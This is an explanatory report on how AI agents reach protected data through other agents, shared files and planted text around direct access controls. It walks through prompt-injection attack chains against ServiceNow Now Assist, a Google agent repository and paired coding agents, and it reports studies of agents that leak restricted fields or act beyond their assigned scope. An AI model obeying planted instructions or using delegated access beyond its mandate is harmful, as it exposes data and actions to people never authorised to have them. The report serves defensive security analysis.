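# Transitive delegation as an access path: how agents and shared services reach protected data around direct access controls

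## Direct access controls and what they leave open

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may use which data and systems, and for what. Most organisations do it with lists. A database, folder or service keeps a list of the identities that may use it and the operations each may perform, and the software refuses everyone else. This works well as long as whoever connects to the data is also whoever wants it. It works less well when programs make requests on each other's behalf, and AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, services or other agents) can make a great many such requests. An agent without access to the data can often get it through another agent that is on the list.

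Suppose a company has a planning agent that helps managers draw up rotas and a finance agent that prepares the monthly accounts. Payroll is a protected asset, meaning data that the company wants only named parties to reach. A manager asks the planning agent what an extra weekend shift would cost. The planning agent queries the payroll table, but the database returns an error because the agent is not on the table's access list. The planning agent then asks the finance agent for the pay of the eleven people on the team. The finance agent is allowed to read payroll because it needs the data for the accounts. It runs the query and returns the rows, and the manager now sees all eleven salaries.

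The database worked correctly both times. Nobody stole a password, and the company had no rule against the finance agent answering other agents' questions. The company wanted payroll to stay inside finance, but it had only written down which identities may query the table.

### What an access list decides

An access list specifies which identities may perform which operations on an asset. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) presents these permissions as a table with a row for each party and a column for each resource, so each access list is one column. In the payroll column, the planning agent's cell is empty and the finance agent's cell contains "read". The table has no cell for "the finance agent, on behalf of the planning agent", so it cannot record what mattered in the payroll case, which was on whose behalf the finance agent was acting.

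Authentication establishes who is connecting, while authorization determines whether that party may do what it has asked to do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, stresses that a system can verify that a request came from a particular agent without establishing whether that agent may make it for this person or this task. It recommends that the system establish whose authority is in use, for what task and through which chain of delegation. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, likewise warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions the organisation has authorised there.

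### Agents, tools and service identities

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a language model inside a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model as new input, and the loop repeats. Tools are the operations the software offers the model, such as searching a mailbox, running code, querying a database or messaging another agent. The model only produces text naming a tool and its inputs. The software makes the call, and to query a database it needs an identity that the database will accept.

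An agent usually acts through a service identity, an account that belongs to a program rather than a person. Companies have used such accounts for decades for jobs like backups. Surapani and colleagues point out that a conventional service account runs a stable program against resources chosen in advance, whereas an agent picks its tools as it goes, uses their output to decide what to do next, and delegates subtasks. A conventional account's permissions could be rather broad without causing much trouble because the code behind it only did one thing. That safeguard is lost when a model decides what the account does next.

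Delegation means having another party act for you, with or without a formal grant. In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues distinguish proper delegation from impersonation. Their example is a nightclub that admits anyone who knows a personal code. With impersonation, you tell a friend your code and she can get in, but the club cannot tell which of you came, and you cannot shut her out without changing your own code. You can revoke a proper delegation separately, and its use is traceable to the person you gave it to. The payroll case fits neither description, because the planning agent never accessed the table under any identity. The finance agent read the figures and passed them on, acting as an intermediary, a party that stands between a requester and an asset and can itself use the asset.

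Companies create such pairs on purpose. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which agents with few privileges fetch information, others review it, and agents with high privileges take the consequential actions. This is sensible because fewer agents then hold dangerous permissions, but it also means that agents with few privileges routinely send requests to agents with high privileges.

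It is a little unclear how common this is. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies and found that in mid-2026 few were deliberately connecting agents to one another. The main exception was coding tools that spawn worker agents. But they count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link, including a shared file system, so a company could have a multi-agent system without intending to build one. They note that agents working for different people in one organisation may already interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

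### Hardy's compiler

The underlying fault is much older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, in a system directory named SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Hardy and his colleagues also had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler permission to write to files in SYSX, which also held Tymshare's billing records.

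Then a user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file for writing because the compiler held a licence for that directory. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and they were lost.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds that each one fails. The compiler could reject any file in another directory, but users had good reasons to send output to other directories. It could reject anything in SYSX, but the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote that code, and some users might have legitimate access to a file there. It could reject the billing file by name, but that was not the only sensitive file, and the compiler would need revising whenever a new one arrived. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became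 wrong when they added the licence for an unrelated and good reason. Similarly, giving a finance agent one more permission can turn a conversation that was harmless last week into a leak, with no change to either agent's code.

Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and could not tell the operating system which one it was using. The term "confused deputy" comes from this confusion and means a program that uses its own authority for a requester who lacks it. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which authority to use. The compiler could then ask to open the debugging file with only the user's authority, and the request for the billing file would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and things other than files also needed protection. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references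 that both identify a file and permit its use. With capabilities, the user could not have given the compiler access to the billing file, because he had no capability for it.

### Ambient authority

The compiler was so easy to misuse because its licence applied automatically. Miller and colleagues named this ambient authority: authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens if the person approaching it is worthy. Someone on an errand for another person cannot ask for that person's right to enter to be checked instead. Ordinary file access works this way on Unix, the family of operating systems behind much of today's server software. A program names a file, and the attempt succeeds or fails according to the account the program runs under.

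*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) illustrates the alternative with two ways of copying a file. The standard copy program receives two file names as text. Since it must be able to open any file the user might name, it has to run with all of the user's access. With a second program, the user's command shell opens both files and passes them to the program, which then needs access only to those two files. (On real systems it still runs with the user's full access, but it doesn't need it.) Like the standard copy program, the finance agent receives a description of some data and uses all of its access to find that data.

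According to Miller and colleagues, the compiler's error was using legitimate access for the wrong purpose. A program that cannot tell its authorities apart cannot tie each one to a purpose. Separate credentials make confused deputies avoidable, but they caution that a program that tries every credential until one works can still be confused in the same way. An agent that responds to each refusal by trying another of its credentials would have this problem.

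### Permission and reach

An access list for payroll data can be accurate in every entry and still not show everyone who can learn the salaries. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission from authority. Permission is what a program may do to the things it can access directly, while authority is the set of effects it can cause, either directly or through permitted dealings with other programs. In their example, Alice may read a file and Bob may not, but Alice may send messages to Bob, and she sends him copies of the text. Bob therefore has authority to read the file without having permission to read it. His authority depends on Alice's permission to read the file, her permission to send him messages, and her habit of passing the text on.

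"Authority" can mean everything a party can obtain or cause, directly or through intermediaries, but writers on agents also use it for a formal grant, so *reach* is a clearer word for the wide sense. Access lists record permission but not reach, which somebody has to work out.

Miller and Shapiro show that the arrangement of permissions alone gives a cautious outer bound on what Bob can reach. If no permitted path runs from Bob to the file, he cannot get at it through any open channel (they leave covert channels aside). If a path exists, he may be able to. Knowing how the programs along the path behave can tighten this bound. For example, if Alice's code never forwards file contents, Bob's reach shrinks although the permissions stay the same. With conventional software, someone can read Alice's code to check this. If Alice is a language model, such a check is mostly impossible, or falls short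 of the standard that protecting a payroll table requires, so whoever must secure the system will often have to assume that Bob can reach the file if a path exists.

### What language models add

Hardy's compiler took a file name in one particular slot, but an agent takes requests in sentences, so a reviewer has no finite set of request types to check. The finance agent's designers built it to answer questions about finance, which let it report individual salaries to other agents even though the designers never decided to offer that service. Models also tend to comply with requests. Reid and colleagues observe that developers generally do not train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them, so an agent is apt to treat a request from another agent as already sanctioned.

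Agents also choose their own steps, so they can find a way around an access control while trying to finish a task, even when nobody intends harm. OpenAI compares how an employee, a conventional program and an agent would each respond if they were processing invoices and found that a subscription to a document-signing service was about to lapse. The employee recognises that renewal is a new commitment and refers it to someone more senior. The conventional program stops because renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewal would help complete the task and try to pay, and the vendor and the amount may both be within its limits. In the payroll case, a conventional program would have logged the database's error and stopped. At Tymshare, a person had to learn the name of the billing file and supply it.

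Prompt injection occurs when an agent treats text in material it reads as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. Engineers fixed a similar weakness in databases by keeping commands and data apart, so that the database engine never runs a user's input as a command. A language model has no such partition, because it handles both instructions and data as text from which it predicts more text. Training and careful marking of outside content make an attack less likely to succeed, but David C thinks there is a good chance that no complete fix will ever come, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". That is a judgement about how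 current models work, not a proof, but it seems prudent to design around it. Prompt injection also lets more people make requests, since a job applicant with no account at the company may be able to steer the agent that reads the CV, and through it any other agents that will answer it.

### Delegation worth keeping

Transitive delegation passes through a chain of parties, so the first party may gain the access of the last. Surapani and colleagues describe a failure in which a coordinating agent summarises the user's task and gives part of the summary to a second agent, which then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the running program but not the user. The call is properly authenticated, but nothing in it links back to what the user was entitled to request. They do not consider transitivity unsafe in itself, but they find that permissions are not deliberately narrowed along the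 chain. For example, an agent asked to summarise documents should not inherit the right to change them.

Forbidding people to pass permissions on does not work well either. Bucci and colleagues call such bans an anti-pattern, because those who need the work done will share a password or relay the requests themselves, and the audit trail then no longer shows who was responsible. (The argument is weaker against cutting the connection between two agents, since an agent that nobody can contact cannot relay anything.)

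A stricter answer is to let the intermediary do only what the requester could have done alone. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) comes close to this. It defines R as the set of permitted (party, resource) pairs, and identifies a confused deputy wherever an agent's action uses a resource for which (agent, resource) is in R but (user, resource) is not. In its example, a user without access to the personnel database asks an agent for all employee salaries, which is plainly a case the condition should cover. Taken literally, though, the condition also covers a finance agent that reads payroll and tells a manager without payroll access only the cost of the weekend shift. The manager needs that figure to do his job, and most companies would be glad for him to have it.

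It is therefore useful to limit what one agent can obtain through another, but setting the limit takes some care. If a finance agent can return totals but never individual rows, a planning agent can obtain far less of the finance agent's data through it. The planning agent can still work out a colleague's salary if it may request the team's total cost with and without that colleague.

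## How a request reaches protected data through an intermediary

The planning agent got the payroll figures by asking the finance agent for them. It could also have used the finance agent's password, or found the figures in a file that the finance agent had saved to a shared folder. Someone outside the company could have tried to get them by putting instructions for an agent in an invoice. These four routes differ in whose identity appears in the database's log and in which check the request passes, so a control that closes one route may leave the others open.

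### The intermediary uses its own authority

Here the caller sends a request to the intermediary, which looks up the answer under its own account and replies. In the payroll case, the database had already refused the planning agent, but it returned the salaries to the finance agent, which was on its access list. That query didn't mention the planning agent, and the database's log entry for it shows only the finance agent.

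ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal requests, and its Now Assist product adds agents. An administrator can choose which identity an agent runs under, according to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*. The default is "dynamic user", which gives the agent the identity of whoever invoked it. The alternative is "AI user", a fixed account with its own roles, for agents that need more access than the people who call them. According to the same documentation, such an agent will succeed even when its caller has lower privileges. Each agent also has an access list, but it only controls who may start the agent. Assuming that it also limits what the agent does afterwards is "a common source of confusion", according to ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio*.

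When one component invokes another, ServiceNow checks the identity of the immediate caller. Suppose a clerk starts an agent that runs as an AI user, and this agent calls a second agent. ServiceNow checks the AI user against the second agent's access list, and the clerk's identity no longer affects the decision.

### The caller uses the intermediary's credential

A credential is whatever a program presents to prove its identity, such as a password, key or token. An intermediary may hand its credential to the caller, leave it where the caller's code can read it, or share an account with the caller. The caller then connects directly to the protected data. For example, a finance agent passes a report to a planning agent and leaves its database token in the file. The planning agent uses the token to query payroll. The log attributes the query to the finance agent, although the planning agent made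 it. The query passes authentication because the token is genuine, and it passes the access list check because the token's owner is on the list.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists these two cases as separate threats. It counts an authorised agent that somebody manipulates as a confused deputy, and a credential that somebody copies and uses elsewhere as theft or replay. A finance agent that answers questions can refuse one or return a total instead of the rows, but once the planning agent holds the token, it can run any query the token permits until the token expires or somebody revokes it.

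Google had a shared account of this kind in the public code repository for its Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents. Outsiders can propose changes to the code, and a triage agent read, labelled and commented on the proposals. Lisichkin (2026), in *I'll Just Call You*, reports that the triage agent commented from a user account with trusted collaborator status. A more privileged agent in the same repository acted only on comments from accounts with that kind of status. In a copy of the setup, Lisichkin submitted a proposal whose text led the triage agent to post a comment that started the privileged agent. The comment passed the access check because it came from a collaborator's account.

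Google hardened the repository but did not pay a reward for the report, because a maintainer would still have had to merge any malicious change. Shortly after Lisichkin's discovery, the project had added another pair of agents with the same weakness. One of them wrote code in an environment where an attacker's commands could have read the shared account's long-lived token and a key to Google's cloud service. Lisichkin could not tell from outside how much access either credential gave.

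### The data ends up where the caller can read it

An intermediary can also read an asset with permission and then write its contents, or something derived from them, to a place with a different access list, such as a ticket, a shared folder, a log or an agent's memory. For example, a finance agent saves its notes for the monthly accounts, including salaries, in a project folder. A week later, a planning agent searches the folder for staffing costs and finds the salaries.

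Both access checks pass, as they should. Payroll's log shows the finance agent reading payroll, and the folder's log shows the planning agent reading the folder. The salaries are now covered by an access list written for project files.

The two agents do not have to exchange messages, so a rule about which agents may call each other does not block this route. The copy also does not have to resemble the original. For example, a note that two people on the team earn nearly double what the others do contains no figure from the payroll table, but a manager who knows the team will learn a lot from it.

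### Text carries the request

In the remaining route, prompt injection, the requester writes text where an agent with more access will later read it during an unrelated task. Surapani and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was only to read, and the finance agent pays. The payment service cannot find out that a sentence in an email started the chain.

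The requester needs only a way to put text where an agent will read it, not an account or a connection to any agent. To obtain data rather than cause a payment, the requester also needs a way to receive the answer, such as an outgoing email or a record they can open.

Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, measured how often this works against a system with sensible access control. A coordinating agent passed users' questions to a database agent, and a notification agent could send email. The database had a public table and a private one with employees' social security numbers. When the user lacked the privilege for the private table, the database agent could not query it or even learn that it existed, so asking directly always failed. The attacker instead put text in the department field of the public table. When a privileged user later asked an ordinary question, such as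 which department Mark works in, the database agent read the field, fetched the social security numbers, and returned them with a request to email them to the attacker's address.

They ran this 3,000 times for each of five models that were current in 2025. GPT-4.1 mini leaked the numbers about once in every four to nine questions, and GPT-4.1 about once in every 17 to 56, depending on the database and whether the attacker knew its layout. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked them. These rates are weak evidence about the models companies use now. But Naik and colleagues point out that even a rate of one in 500 could mean a leak within five days in a company of 100 people.

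Two of Naik and colleagues' variations are more likely to stay relevant. In one, they removed the notification agent and had the planted text ask for the private data to be copied into the public table. Claude Sonnet 4, which had never emailed the data, copied it about once in 78 questions on the smallest database and once in 500 on the largest. They guess that its training had taught it to be wary of suspicious email addresses. In the other, they kept Claude Sonnet 4 as the coordinator but used GPT-4.1 mini for the agents below it, and the attack succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 questions. The weaker model had paraphrased the planted text, so the coordinator received what looked like an ordinary request from another agent. Using the most resistant model as the coordinator therefore doesn't help much if a weaker one reads the incoming material.

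Text in a document can have the same effect as a malicious agent. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a household system in which a search agent from an outside supplier works alongside an agent that controls the door lock. The supplier could give the search agent instructions to ask for the door to be opened. A search agent without those instructions could make the same request after reading a web page that contains them, and the lock agent could not tell the two requests apart.

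### The ServiceNow case

Aaron Costello, who led security research at the software security company AppOmni, found a path through Now Assist that combined planted text with a copy of protected data left in a readable place. He set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One categorises support tickets by reading and summarising their fields. The other can read, create and update many kinds of records, including tickets. He also created a low-privilege user who could open tickets but not read anyone else's. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

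1. The user opened a ticket and wrote text in its description asking for the contents of another ticket, which the access list barred this user from reading.
2. The administrator set the categorising agent to work on the user's ticket.
3. The agent read the description and treated the text as an instruction. It could not edit records itself, so the platform searched for an agent that could and found the record-management agent.
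4. The record-management agent read the restricted ticket and copied its contents into the user's ticket.
5. The user opened the ticket, which was their own, and read what was now in it.

Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the person who started the interaction, unless an administrator configures them otherwise. The platform therefore attributed steps 3 and 4 to the administrator, who was allowed to read the one ticket and edit the other. Step 5 was also allowed, because the user was reading their own ticket. In further tests, Costello got the agents to give a user the administrator role and, where outgoing email was available, to send record contents out of the system.

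The agents were running as dynamic users, a setting that limits them to their invoker's permissions. This limit only helps if the invoker is also the person who wants the data, as when a low-privileged user calls an agent directly. Here an administrator had started the task, so the planted text got an administrator's access. The confused-deputy condition in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* would not flag the case either, because it compares the agent's permissions with those of the authenticated user who initiated the task.

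Three default settings let the categorising agent recruit the other one:

- **The language model supported discovery**, the feature by which the platform looks for an agent to do what the current one cannot. Both of the models that customers could choose supported it. (AppOmni names ServiceNow's own model as the default and ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* names Azure OpenAI, but for this purpose it makes no difference.)
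- **The two agents were on the same team.** Agents can only invoke others on their team, and the platform automatically groups all the agents that a company deploys to the same chat assistant. AppOmni says that customers often do not realise this has happened.
- **The record-management agent was discoverable.** Every agent becomes discoverable when somebody publishes it, although ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer* describes a switch for changing this.

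The recruitment depended on all three, and on tools that ran without human approval. AppOmni recommends "supervised" mode, in which a person approves each action, for any tool that edits records or sends email.

ServiceNow replied that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risk. Costello partly agreed. The Hacker News quoted him in November 2025 as saying that "it isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour as defined by the default options. AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such attacks, so it has an interest in making them sound alarming, but ServiceNow confirmed how this one worked. The attack was a demonstration, and the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, lists it as risk research, not an incident. It is separate from a vulnerability in the same product that ServiceNow patched, according to CyberScoop.

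ServiceNow has since added a control called role masking, which Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, dates to December 2025. An administrator must list the roles that a dynamic-user agent may use, and the agent runs with only the listed roles that its invoker also has. A careful list would probably have prevented the promotion to administrator, but it seems less likely to have prevented the copying, since an agent that manages tickets needs a role that can read and edit them. Role masking does not apply to agents that run as AI users.

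### One coding agent reconfigures another

In the ServiceNow case, one agent called another. In September 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger described a path that involves no such call in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. Developers often run two coding agents, such as GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, on the same codebase, perhaps to have one review the other's work. Each agent's settings files determine which commands it may run without asking and which outside tools it loads.

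Rehberger had earlier shown that planted text could lead a coding agent to loosen its own settings. Some vendors responded by requiring the developer's permission for such changes. But an agent could still write to other files, including another agent's settings. In his later demonstration, text that Copilot read led it to add a tool chosen by the attacker to Claude Code's configuration. When the developer next used Claude Code, it loaded the tool and ran the attacker's code. Claude Code could then loosen Copilot's settings.

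The operating system's file permissions allowed the write, since both agents usually run under the developer's account, which can edit the settings of either. No protected data moved at this stage, but the attacker could now get Claude Code to use whatever access it had for things the developer had never approved.

Agents can endanger one another even where no protocol lets one delegate tasks to another. In Rehberger's path, a shared folder was enough. Reid and colleagues write that a confused deputy can arise between agents only where such protocols exist. That may be right for the case they have in mind, in which an agent acts on a peer's request, but a company that used it to test whether its agents could endanger one another would miss Rehberger's path.

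Microsoft, which owns GitHub, judged the demonstration not severe enough to need an immediate fix, but said it might look at improving its defences. Rehberger recommends preventing agents from accessing each other's configuration and requiring the user's approval before an agent writes to configuration files. Willison (2025) noted that well-designed agents had by then locked their own settings, but that running several agents reintroduced the vulnerability. Kaplan (March 2026) found in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* that the technique still worked even as agents' own protections improved.

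### Paths that need no attacker

The ServiceNow, Google and coding-agent cases each required someone to plant text. The other three routes can open even when everyone involved is trying to be useful. For example, a finance agent may reveal too much in an answer, save its notes in the wrong folder or include a token in a file because the next agent seems to need it.

The best evidence that a request can reach protected data through an intermediary comes from *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing how a company's agents fail when they work together. In one of its simulations, an employee asks an assistant a legitimate planning question that doesn't mention private data. The assistant can only see a public directory, so it passes the question to a specialist agent in human resources, finance or security, which can read the full record. In one run, an employee called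 Alex asked about a project's third-quarter budget. Company policy allowed Alex to see six fields, including the project's owner and its public budget status. The finance agent returned four more, including a supplier's sealed bid of $2,437,910, and the assistant relayed them all to Alex.

Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs. All ten models leaked at least once. The lowest count was one run in nine, and four models leaked in all nine. The specialist had a tool for checking who was asking and what that person was allowed to see, but never used it. The assistant passed on restricted information 70 of the 73 times a specialist disclosed it.

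The specialists never disclosed anyone's pay in the 30 human resources runs, but they disclosed performance ratings in 21 of them. The models apparently recognised pay as sensitive, but nobody had asked for it in these runs, so the result doesn't show what they would do if another agent asked for it directly, as in the payroll case. Withholding the most obviously private field is also different from checking what the requester is allowed to see.

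Ma and colleagues chose a vulnerable configuration, in which the specialist's objective was to answer completely, the restricted fields were relevant to the question, and the request carried no permissions. Their figures therefore do not estimate how often companies' agents leak, but they do show that such a system can leak without being attacked. When they changed the handoff to include the requester's identity and a list of permitted fields, they found no leaks in 20 new runs with one model, and the assistant still responded each time. With so few runs, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 16 per cent.

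Agents can also exceed their assignments without being asked. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) studies agents that share infrastructure, each with a written record of the resources it is responsible for, on a platform that technically permits more. It compares them to an engineer who restarts another team's service without being asked. Nothing blocks the restart, but it is still an incident. The agents could have completed their tasks without touching another agent's resources. The paper does not treat the excess permission as a misconfiguration, because permissions are coarse and change slowly, while assignments are fine-grained and can change by the hour. When an agent acts outside its assignment, the platform records a successful action rather than a denial.

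The right remedy depends on which kind of path a system has. A filter for planted instructions would not have caught Alex's question, which contained none. Passing the requester's permissions along with the request stopped that kind of leak in the simulation, but it would not have protected the ServiceNow ticket, because the requester on record was an administrator who could read everything.

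## What security assessments usually check and what they miss

A company needs to know which of these paths it has before it can choose the right remedy, and companies usually look for weaknesses by commissioning a security assessment. Suppose the company with the planning agent and the finance agent commissions one before letting managers use the agents. The assessors review who has access to what, run a penetration test on each agent, review the network's segmentation and scan for vulnerabilities. They do this work competently and find nothing wrong, even though a manager can still get salaries by asking the planning agent.

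### The four usual checks

An access review checks whether each identity still needs its access. The reviewer finds the finance agent on payroll's access list, asks the head of finance why, and learns that it prepares the monthly accounts. The planning agent isn't on the list, so the reviewer doesn't ask about it. If somebody had added the planning agent by mistake, the review would have caught it, but here the list is correct.

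In a penetration test, testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find out what an intruder could do. They run the planning agent in a separate environment and try to make it read payroll. They fail because it has no access to payroll, and manipulating it doesn't change that. They then confirm that the finance agent rejects requests from outsiders. The finance agent still reports salaries to other agents inside the company, but that looks like its job. An academic penetration test, *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (2025), ran 13 attack scenarios against five models in each of two agent frameworks, 130 cases in all, to compare how well they resisted hostile prompts. The comparison may help a company choose a model, but it can't show what the company's own agents can get from one another, because that depends on permissions the company sets.

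Segmentation divides a network into zones and limits which machines may connect across them. A segmentation review checks whether a machine in one zone can open a connection to a machine in another. Payroll accepts connections only from the finance zone, so the planning agent cannot connect to it. But the company has deliberately allowed the two agents to exchange messages, and the salaries come back over that connection. The firewall rule checks only addresses and ports, so it permits this traffic whatever the messages contain.

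A vulnerability scan compares a company's software and settings with a catalogue of known flaws, and no program in the payroll case has such a flaw. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* claims that scanners of source code and third-party libraries cannot detect an agent's prompts, tools, memory or traffic with other agents. Cycode is a vendor in this market, and the claim is a little too strong, since developers often keep prompts and tool definitions with the code. But a scanner that found the finance agent's prompt there would still have no rule for deciding whether that agent should answer the planning agent.

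### Reviewers consider one identity and one asset at a time

The access review missed the path because the reviewer checked one entry at a time, each listing an identity, an asset, and the permitted operations. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that a workflow needs a separate decision at every boundary it crosses. Reading a record, sending it to an outside service, and sharing a draft with a second agent require separate permissions, and holding one does not imply holding another. The reviewer confirmed that the finance agent may read payroll, but nobody considered who it may share that data with.

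A restriction can also be lost between two components that both work properly. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues the agent a credential that gives it general permission to send mail. The mail service checks that the credential is valid, so it would also deliver the summary if the agent addressed it to Bob. A reviewer who saw that the user had approved an email and that the agent had permission to send email would probably find no problem.

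They express the requirement as a condition on effects. Take everything that the credentials and rules in force would allow to happen, and describe it in the terms of the policy that the user approved. All of it must fall within what the policy permits:

*effects the controls allow* ⊆ *effects the policy permits*

The mail system fails because delivery to Bob is in the left set but not the right one. For payroll, the company would first have to write down who may learn a salary.

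Observing the system in use can also miss excessive access because, as Zhou and Zhang note, a normal run may leave that access unused. If managers have asked only about rotas, three months of logs may contain no salary requests, but that doesn't show that the finance agent would refuse one. Zhou and Zhang therefore want evaluators to examine both what the agents did and what unauthorised effects remain possible.

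### Testers examine agents alone

Each agent in the payroll case behaves acceptably by itself. The planning agent asks another agent for help, and the finance agent answers a question about finance. Testers often replace a dependency with a stand-in that returns made-up data, but if they do this with the finance agent, the test can't show whether the planning agent can get protected data through the real one.

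Agents that each pass their own tests can still fail when they interact, a problem Reid and colleagues call the agent-system evaluation gap. They propose assembling all the agents in the configuration the company will deploy, with the same infrastructure, and letting them interact over several rounds in a controlled environment. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026), the Australian government's summary of their report, gives companies the same advice.

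Testers don't do this more because it takes so many tests. Reid and colleagues point out that the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, and that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, so every test needs repeating. Twenty agents form 380 ordered pairs and 6,840 chains of three agents. If one chain leaks once in 500 attempts, testers need about 1,500 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it leak. Most of those chains will have no permitted connection behind them, but testers can't rule them out without knowing which connections exist.

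A company can still learn how readily an agent follows planted instructions by testing it alone, but these tests won't show what the agent's answer will trigger in other systems.

### Shared services belong to somebody else

When the finance agent saved notes containing salaries in a project folder, responsibility for that data passed from the finance department to the IT department, which owns the folder. The finance department's reviewers assessed the agent and the payroll table. The IT department's reviewer confirmed that everyone with access to the folder works on the project. None of them had any reason to check what the agent writes there.

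In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which contains a scenario with a similar gap. A company deploys an agent that sorts support tickets and looks up customers' accounts. It adds a scheduling component from an outside supplier without thoroughly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions, which lets the attacker use sensitive account functions. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

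An assessor assigned to the ticket agent could have tested it well without ever opening the scheduling component. According to the guidance, tools may also operate outside the boundary the company monitors, so there may be no record of what they did.

### Logs name the intermediary

Assessors often check logs to see how people and programs use a system in practice, but logs are little help when an intermediary acts under its own identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate this with a procurement agent. A company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates its permissions only at first deployment. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The agencies call this a confused deputy.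 Every action runs under a trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and the company detects the attack late.

Reid and colleagues describe how a company can identify the agent responsible for an action and still not know who authorised it. The agent may use a shared account, it may serve many people with no record of whom each task was for, or the company may never have linked it to an accountable person. They consider these gaps fixable with mature standards, so this is perhaps the least excusable reason for an assessment's blind spots. O'Reilly's *Who Authorized That*, an article for practitioners, makes the related complaint that logs may record one service calling another without showing that anybody authorised the delegation.

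In the payroll case, the database logged a refused query and, seconds later, an accepted one for the same table. An assessor who compared the entries by time might notice the connection. But if the planning agent had gone straight to the finance agent, as it might after an earlier refusal, the log would have contained no refused query.

### Intended behaviour gets no vulnerability number

Scanning and patching only address flaws that someone has declared. Usually, a researcher reports a problem, the vendor accepts it and issues a fix, and the problem gets a public identifier that scanners can match to the affected versions. ServiceNow regarded the behaviour Costello found as intended, so scanners had no faulty version to detect and customers had no patch to install.

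*Delegation Without Trust* reports similar weaknesses in frameworks for building agents. It describes them as missing authorisation features rather than exploitable defects. None of the frameworks is presented as an authorisation system.

Vendors have a reasonable case here. A finance agent that answers other agents is useful, and whether a given answer is a leak depends on a policy that only the customer knows. A clean scan and an up-to-date patch record therefore provide almost no evidence about indirect paths. An assessor has to compare the configuration with what the company intended, so someone must have written that down.

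### Connections change after the review

An assessment describes a system on the day it is done. In the procurement scenario, the agent's permissions may have been sensible until other agents began to depend on it. With automatic grouping like Now Assist's, a new agent can be connected to several others without anyone deciding that it should be. Reid and colleagues warn that customers can start using agents to deal with a service built for humans. The company is then connected to an agent it does not govern, without having changed anything itself.

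A tool can also change without being noticed. Zhou and Zhang describe a tool that begins forwarding data to an external service while its name and accepted inputs stay the same. A reviewer who compared this month's list of tools with last month's would find no difference.

Even a complete and current access review can mislead about the effect of a later change. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that schedules an authorised data export before the company withdraws permission from the agent's manager. If the agent's own permission came only through the manager, the export must fail. If the company had also granted it directly, the export may go ahead. A list of who can do what, made before the withdrawal, is identical in both cases.

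Choi and colleagues prove that many different sets of grants can produce the same list of who has access now, yet respond differently when a grant is revoked. Suppose a company grants a permission to one agent, which grants it to the next, and so on down a line of N agents. The company or any agent might also have granted it directly to an agent further down, skipping those in between. There are N(N−1)/2 possible shortcuts, and none of them changes who can reach whom through the grants. But each one affects who keeps access if somebody later revokes the other grants to the agent at its end. Five agents allow ten shortcuts, so at least 2¹⁰, or 1,024, arrangements give the same access today but respond differently to some future revocation. A reviewer who wants to know whether removing one grant will close a path needs the record of who granted what, as well as the list of who has access now.

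### What the guidance asks assessors to examine

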